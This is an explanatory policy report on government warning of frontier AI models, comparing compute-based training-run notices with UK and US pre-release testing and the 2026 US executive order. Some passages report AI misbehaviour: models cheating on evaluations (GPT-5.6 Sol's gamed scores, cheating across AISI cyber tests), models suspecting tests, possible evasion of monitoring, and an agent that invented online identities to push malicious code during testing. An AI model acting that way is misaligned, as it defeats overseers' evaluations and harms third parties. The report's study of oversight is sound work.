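# Advance notification of large AI training runs compared with testing before release

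## Warnings and the stages of building a model

Advance notification and pre-release testing are two ways for a government to learn of a powerful new AI model before the public can use it. Under advance notification, a developer tells the government about a large training run (the continuous process of producing a model on a cluster of computers) before or during the run. In pre-release testing, a government body or an outside evaluator tries out the finished or nearly finished model. The United States required notices of planned runs from 2023 until January 2025, the European Union's AI Act requires notification, and the British and American governments run institutes that test models.

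A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out tasks on a computer, and a skill that helps a programmer find security flaws also helps someone trying to break into computer systems. Until recently, governments learned of a new leading model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier, as Belfield noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on AI institutions modelled on nuclear ones. A government that wants time to prepare for a dangerous new capability has to decide at which stage it should be told about a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may choose measures that fail or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

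### From the cluster to the public

A model begins with a cluster, thousands of specialised chips wired together in one or more buildings. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Outsiders can follow this stage even if no one reports it. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images and local permits, and assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. The dates are approximate, since clouds hide sites and permits lag behind the work. They also show only when capacity becomes available, not how it is used, and a site big enough for an enormous training run may be running older models for users instead.

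Next, the developer plans a run, choosing the model's size, the amount of data and the number of chips. During pretraining, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text and other data. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or agent, partly by showing it good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications. According to the same report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from size alone.

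Once the model is good enough, the developer can use it internally for programming or for research into the next model. Outsiders know particularly little about this internal use. Outside testers then examine the model if the developer invites them or the law requires it. Next, the developer may give selected customers a limited release, and finally it releases the model widely, so that anyone can buy access or download it. In practice, internal use can overlap with post-training, testers may receive an early version, and some models skip the limited release.

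### What a government can learn from a warning

Lead time is how long before a model's wide release a government receives a signal about it. A government that hears on 1 March of a model widely released on 1 September has six months of lead time. Officials can measure lead time only after release, because release dates slip and some models never come out. Lead time overstates the useful time if, before release, the model causes harm during internal use or thieves copy it from the developer's computers.

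A government may learn from a signal that a model is coming, when it will arrive, or what it will be able to do, but few signals provide all three. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, discusses the underlying problem as "determination time". A developer can estimate before training how much computing power a model will need, but it can have evaluation results only after development. Nobody can observe the model's effect on the public until after deployment.

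An early notice is strong evidence that a model is coming, since few companies would commit tens of thousands of chips to a run they did not mean to finish. It is moderate evidence of when the model will be released. The developer knows roughly how long the run will take, but post-training and commercial decisions come afterwards. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement.

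An early notice is a weak guide to what the model will be able to do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) favour using the amount of computation as a first filter for regulators, but only as a first filter. Computation correlates with the model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each link is loose and the errors add up. Heim and Koessler call the result "a very crude proxy for risk". They also cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more computation would. An official who hears that a run ten times larger than last year's is about to start can reasonably expect the model to be a better programmer, but can only guess whether it will break into a well-defended network unaided.

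Testing shows more directly than notification what a model can do, but it comes later. Testers can see how far the model gets in attacking a practice network. By then, the release is usually near and the developer's competitors already know the model exists. The results also need careful interpretation. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which models do better in tests than in the messier conditions of real work. Each result also applies only to the version tested.

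The value of a vague early warning depends on how much of the preparation would be the same whatever the model turned out to do, and quite a lot would be. With a few weeks, a government could brief the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks, press them to install existing security fixes, and arrange access and staff for its own testers. With several months, it could get software makers to search critical programs for unknown flaws using models already on sale, replace equipment too old to patch, recruit testers with the right security clearances, and write new tests for the dangers it fears most.

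The months of warning matter because defenders are slow to adapt. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of AI in cyber defence, warns that they often adopt new AI tools later than attackers do, which can leave flaws unpatched for long periods. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) covers a wider range of measures that inhibit dangerous uses, block or soften the first harm, or limit the damage afterwards. It expects some adaptation to happen by default, but expects sufficient adaptation to require foresight and considerable investment.

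Other preparation requires knowing what the model can do. A health ministry cannot decide which drugs to stockpile just from knowing that a large training run is under way. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how the US government could detect AI threats, proposes regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. These could provide information between the notice and the test, since the researchers may have a fair idea of what a model will be able to do while it is still in training. But their answers would be opinions, and they may be wrong about their own model or reluctant to alarm anyone.

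### How long a run takes to pass a threshold

Existing notification rules depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (a calculation on numbers with a decimal point). Chip makers advertise speed in operations per second, so a chip's total depends on how long it runs. Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. About 53,000 of these chips would need a week at that speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The 2023 US order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

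A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will need before the run starts. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, all active on every token, would need about 10^26 operations (FLOP) to train on 17 trillion tokens. Companies already do this arithmetic for their budgets, so they could give a plan notice when they intend to train above a threshold. A crossing notice comes later, when the run passes the threshold. Belfield argues for notice of planned runs, to which governments might in time add a risk assessment and even an approval before training starts. He thinks the burden would be small, because only a few companies can carry out runs of this size, and only once or twice a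 year.

How far apart the two notices fall depends on the speed of the cluster:

duration = training compute / (cluster's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved)

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) defines a cluster's peak speed as the number of chips multiplied by the maximum speed of each. No real run sustains this speed, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some break down. If a run achieves 40% of the peak, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations each second. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days, and 10^26 in about 29 days. A cluster ten times larger takes about 7 hours and 3 days, respectively. The assumed percentage matters less than the size of the cluster. At 30%, the smaller cluster would need 39 days to reach 10^26, and at 50% it would need 23.

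The largest sites of 2026 have a peak of more than 10^21 operations per second. Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one as the peak performance of a single NVIDIA H100 chip. That peak is about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a technical reference site. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents therefore has a peak of almost 10^20 operations per second. The largest site in the world was that size in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the nine months in an earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In late 2026 the two largest sites that Epoch AI lists are Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and Stargate Abilene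 in Texas, with 1,019,000.

The table applies the formula, again at 40% of peak, to these sites and to a smaller Chinese one described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is for a run as large as the one that trained xAI's Grok 4, the largest that Epoch AI knows of.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 3.6 days | 36 days | 181 days |
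| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 146 days |
| Stargate Abilene, late 2026 | 1,019,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 14 days |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 5 hours | 2 days | 10 days |

For the largest American sites, the faster case fits 2026, though most runs will take longer than these best-case figures. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and the same chips also serve users. Several companies share Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which had to cover research, training and running its products. A developer that gives a run a tenth of Stargate Abilene would again need 29 days to reach 10^26. However, the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer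 that trains in that format could beat the times in the table.

At a steady pace, the share of a training run completed when it crosses a notification threshold equals the threshold divided by the run's total compute, whatever cluster it uses. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP crosses 10^25 when it is 2% complete and 10^26 when it is 20% complete. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP crosses 10^26 with only 9% of the work left, so the crossing notice comes near the end. The size of the cluster determines how many days the remaining work takes. After crossing 10^26 FLOP, a run like Grok 4's would have about 117 days left on Colossus 1 as it was in September 2024, and under 12 days at Stargate Abilene.

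Developers have mostly used bigger clusters to train bigger models. If they used them only to finish the same runs sooner, warning time would shrink with every new site. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year. Recent large runs often take up to 90 days, according to an Epoch researcher's comment on the post *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*. A 90-day run on a cluster of 10^21 operations per second would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP and pass 10^26 on its third day. However, data on the leading companies' private models have been thin since early 2025, and the shift towards post-training could have broken the trend without outsiders noticing.

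Economics also limits how long a run can usefully last. A developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and at some point it overtakes one that started earlier. If these improvements together multiply what a given budget can achieve by a factor of g each year, the best length for a run is 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI's central estimates of 3 for algorithms and 1.35 for hardware give 8.6 months, and its range is about 6 to 14 months. A crossing notice could not normally come earlier than this before the end of pretraining.

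In a long run on a large cluster, a notice triggered by crossing the threshold comes days after training starts, possibly with months of training left. A notice triggered by the plan to train can come before training starts. How early it comes depends on what counts as a plan, since a developer may reserve the chips six months ahead and still be changing the size of the model in the last week before training.

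## Testing before release by the UK and US institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to build the evidence for government decisions about AI risks, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Its US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Both institutes rely on developers to hand over their models voluntarily.

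### What the testers do

With the least access, testers use the same interface as a customer, and the model refuses dangerous requests. Testers who see only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a skill or is declining to use it, so developers often give the US body versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI also tests this way. In July 2026 it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that screen for hacking requests, to measure the most its test models could do, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

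With deeper access, testers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and may notice that a model suspects it is being tested or plans to cheat. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI tracks, in its tests before release, how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving from its actions or written reasoning. Company records provide still deeper access. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also told it about incidents during internal use. METR wanted to know whether future models might learn to evade the company's monitoring. It concluded that an ordinary test before release cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

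The US body concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AISI covers similar ground, and also tests how well safeguards hold up and whether a model would sabotage research into AI safety. AISI runs two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a flaw in a small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out an attack with many steps on a larger practice network. In spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these longer attacks.

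Both developers and officials receive the test results. In March 2026, a minister told Parliament that AISI had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the United States, evaluators from across government can take part in testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who work on AI and national security. The American agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so the public may never learn some of the results.

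### From the first agreements to 2026

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart. The American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to MeriTalk. The two institutes then tested two models together, publishing a report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

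Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The UK institute, AISI, notes that it replaced "Safety" with "Security" on 14 February. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025) told its advisers. Testing continued, and by October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

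On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models not yet released. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day, having expanded its work with Google DeepMind the previous December. CAISI was renamed again after a presidential order in September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported.

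The most prominent British test of the year was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic did not release the model generally because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister later told the House of Lords that AISI had access to both Mythos and its sister model Fable before release.

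AISI's access to new models became less dependable in September. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first Anthropic model AISI had missed. Three weeks later, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

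AISI still has some access to models before release. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, the Cabinet Office said in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes a 2 December report on AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off. The report also covers a model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not disclose.

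### How long the testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its latest models from months to days. Governments publish so little that it is hard to check how widespread the change was. On 14 January, a minister declined to tell a member of Parliament whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

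Private testers publish more than the institutes do. Most of the dated testing windows below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the blogger miclchen that quotes developers' and testers' documents. SecureBio, one of the testers, specialises in biological risks.

| Model | Tester | Time with the model | Start of access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
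| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK and US institutes | Not published | Not published | October 2024 |
| o1 | UK and US institutes | Not published | Not published | December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | Early 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 4 weeks | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | 7 days | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | 4 November 2025 | November 2025 |
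| Gemini 3 | AISI | Not published | Not published | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside testers | 8 days | Late 2025 | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testers | 3 working days | Early 2026 | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 2 April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Not published | Not published | April 2026, selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Not published | Not published | By September 2026 |
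| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | None before release | None before release | 1 September 2026, approved partners only |

Only one government window in the table, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, has exact dates at both ends. The private windows are only a rough guide to the rest, since a government with a formal agreement may get a model earlier than a nonprofit. The two published windows from 2026 are three working days and eight days, which fits the 2025 report of windows lasting days instead of months. The windows do not show a steady decline, though. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks in the summer of 2025, and the windows in the table involve different developers and testers. The US order of June 2026 asks for a longer window, of up to 30 days with certain models before their first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*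 (2026).

Testers also need time to produce results, so a government gets less warning of what a model can do than of its release. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release but had preliminary results only on 1 August, six days before release. A government in METR's position would have had only those six days' notice of roughly what the model could do.

### What a capped test misses

Testers must decide how much computation a model may use on each task before they stop it and record a failure. In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed how much this choice matters. AISI gave leading models the same tasks with larger and larger token budgets, instead of scoring each model once at a fixed budget. The tasks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health care.

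On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On public software engineering tests, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On a health benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

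A token cap limits agents most on long tasks. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found that the minimum number of tokens needed for success grew with the time a skilled person would take. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones, one of AISI's practice networks, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Results vary widely around the trend, and AISI has checked it only for cyber and software tasks, but those matter most for a warning about hacking.

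AISI also calculated a time horizon for each model, defined here as the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Progress was also faster under the higher cap. AISI had estimated under the lower cap that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, but for models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper under the higher one.

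The AISI study did not examine the length of testing windows, but its results give reason to doubt short ones. Testers can run many attempts at once, but the steps within each attempt have to happen in order. If a model wrote 50 million tokens in sequence at an assumed 100 tokens a second, the attempt would last almost six days. Real attempts are usually faster, because much of the total is text that the model reads rather than writes. But testers also have to set up the tasks, repeat the runs and check what the model did, and three working days leave little time for that. If scores are still rising when the window closes, the testers have learned only the minimum that the model can do, so a worrying result from a short test is stronger evidence than a reassuring one.

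AISI now tests at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. If the forecasts prove reliable, they would help when there is little time to test a model before release.

### Testing as a warning

The main argument for relying on tests is that they measure capability directly. Their results indicate what kind of preparation to start with, and the developer can fix weak safeguards before anyone outside has the model.

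Tests should also raise fewer false alarms. A notice based on training compute arrives for every run above the threshold, even if the finished model is no more dangerous than those already on sale. A government that gets too many false alarms may start to ignore warnings. A test can show that there is less reason to worry. The two governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026) found that the new Chinese model trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks.

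Direct measurement can still give very different answers depending on how it is scored. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the tasks that take a person 11.3 hours, counting the model's attempts at cheating as failures. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, beyond the range where it considers its test reliable (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A minister given only one of these estimates would have had a badly distorted picture of the model. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations that summer.

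The tests can also go wrong, which may stop the warnings they provide. In 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed and AISI found no real-world harm, but AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of the year's most important models came out during the pause.

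Critics of the British system worry more about its dependence on goodwill. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing in the UK, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity overall than the American body. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes both and gives the government's reply that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. The reply is fair in that one missed model does not mean the system has failed, but this one was a version of Mythos with relaxed safeguards, among the models a government would most want to see in advance.

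In July researchers had warned members of Parliament that Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems, and a Commons committee published a similar warning the next day (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law. A British law might have little effect on a company that puts a White House request first, especially if the company could respond by launching later in Britain. The US government is better placed because the leading developers are American, but its agreements are also voluntary. They do little to secure early access to Chinese models, which the US body may have to download like everyone else. For instance, it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released for anyone to download on 16 June 2026.

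Even developers willing to accept outside testing usually start it late, perhaps after weeks of internal use. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's safety documentation, the company's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, before the model was announced in April. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) acknowledged that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

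## The 2026 US order on access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to outside partners. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April, prompted the order. The order names the officials in charge but does not require developers to take part.

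### The text of the order

The order is titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section set a 60-day deadline for two tasks, which it assigned to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which defends civilian networks).

The first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold past which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a say in designing the process but is not listed among those the director consults about the threshold.

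The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government also jointly choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen early users themselves, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

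Other parts of the order indicate how the government wanted to use the time. The order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. It was due by 2 July, and the White House launched it in mid-July. The order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

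The order states that nothing in its third section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

### When the 30 days start

The order counts the window back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which comes before public release. The government's lead time before wide release is therefore its own period of access plus the time between the partner release and the public one. News reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release, as the German broadcaster DW did in July.

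OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July, 13 days later. If the government had used a full 30-day window before the partner release, it would have had the model for 43 days before the public did. It would get more warning if a model stayed with partners for several months. The order does not specify what the 30 days count back from if a developer skips the partner stage, but public release is the natural reading.

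The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum. A developer that hands over a model two days before its partners get it still complies with the text, so the order doesn't guarantee any lead time.

The provision on models "under development" could give officials a much earlier signal. The order sets no earliest date for asking about a designation, so a developer could ask during post-training, or even send a checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model) from the middle of pretraining. Officials would learn from the question alone that a strong model was on the way. Developers also have a commercial reason to ask early, since they want to know whether their next model will fall under the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

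Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials at an August briefing encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. Sharing late makes sense for testing because a result applies only to the version tested, but it gives up most of the extra warning that the order allows. A developer could still ask about a designation months before handing over the model, though no developer has published the date of such a request.

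### From 90 days to 30

By early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reported that the draft order that month allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and that the signed version cut this to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

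The White House called off the signing of the earlier version on 21 May, when technology executives had already gathered there for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, relays reports, which it marks as unconfirmed, that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had lobbied Trump directly, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that wanted 14 days. The website also describes the 90-day review as mandatory, whereas BGR describes access of "up to" 90 days. BGR's account is the better guide because it compares the two texts.

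The disagreement within the administration had lasted for months. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, one side worried that advanced models would greatly accelerate cyberattacks. The White House makes the case for regulatory restraint in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach" and argues that America must lead in AI without burdening innovators.

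A developer that holds back a finished model for 90 days loses a quarter of a year's sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. A 30-day window is slightly longer than METR's four weeks with GPT-5, the longest dated testing window in the previous section. It gives the government time to run tests with large token budgets and to repeat them. It is less adequate for repairing what the tests reveal, because software makers have to write each fix and thousands of organisations then have to install it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible gaps in the scheme: the review may be too short, major developers may decline to take part, and the criteria for covered models may be too narrow.

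### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the final version to a group of companies that also included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Even the companies that attended have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

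The public therefore knows the contents only through unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefing. By their account, the framework covers only closed-source models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, that are among the most capable available and could endanger national security. It does not make clear how officials will judge capability or danger. The order's text does not distinguish closed-source models from open-weight ones, which anyone can download, so the framework seems to have narrowed the scheme. An open-weight model could be well above the NSA's cyber threshold and still fall outside the scheme.

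This leaves out the leading Chinese models, which are mostly open-weight. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for two of them, Kimi K3 and Qwen. An unnamed source told Axios that the scheme depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and that China does not care about that. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the August briefing told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

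The framework also reportedly limits how a developer's own employees can use a model during the government's review. The model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that earlier governance proposals had often overlooked internal use. If the account is right, the rule would reduce the chance of harm inside the company while officials are testing the model. It would not cover the weeks of internal use before the review starts, and a late submission lengthens that period.

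It is still unclear which organisations qualify as trusted partners and whether foreign governments can. The second question directly affects Britain's AISI, because the White House later asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them.

The administration has given little explanation for the secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 9 September, 28 groups asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret but argued that a rulebook known only to the largest companies favours those companies and leaves Congress to legislate without seeing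 it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework's release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

Secrecy may also weaken the framework as a source of warning. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer their models, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. A government is least likely to have already heard from a new developer with an unexpectedly capable model.

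### Whether the review is a licence in practice

Critics on the left and right argue that the government already decides which models may be released. Their main evidence is that on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic, which had unveiled the models only days earlier, took both offline.

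Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, starting with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). But the company objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default", in a statement quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The administration lifted the limits on 8 July. A White House official denied that this amounted to approval, saying OpenAI did not need any, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

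Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market cannot freely refuse a request. He fears that a president could use this power to favour a political party or a friendly company. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

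The order's wording does not rule out what happened. Its disclaimer of a licensing requirement covers only the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on export controls. A developer that declines the review breaks no rule in the order, but it has reason to expect trouble. Still, both of the critics' main cases came before the framework existed, when officials were improvising. They show that the government was willing to intervene, but they are weaker evidence of how it treats a company that now declines to take part.

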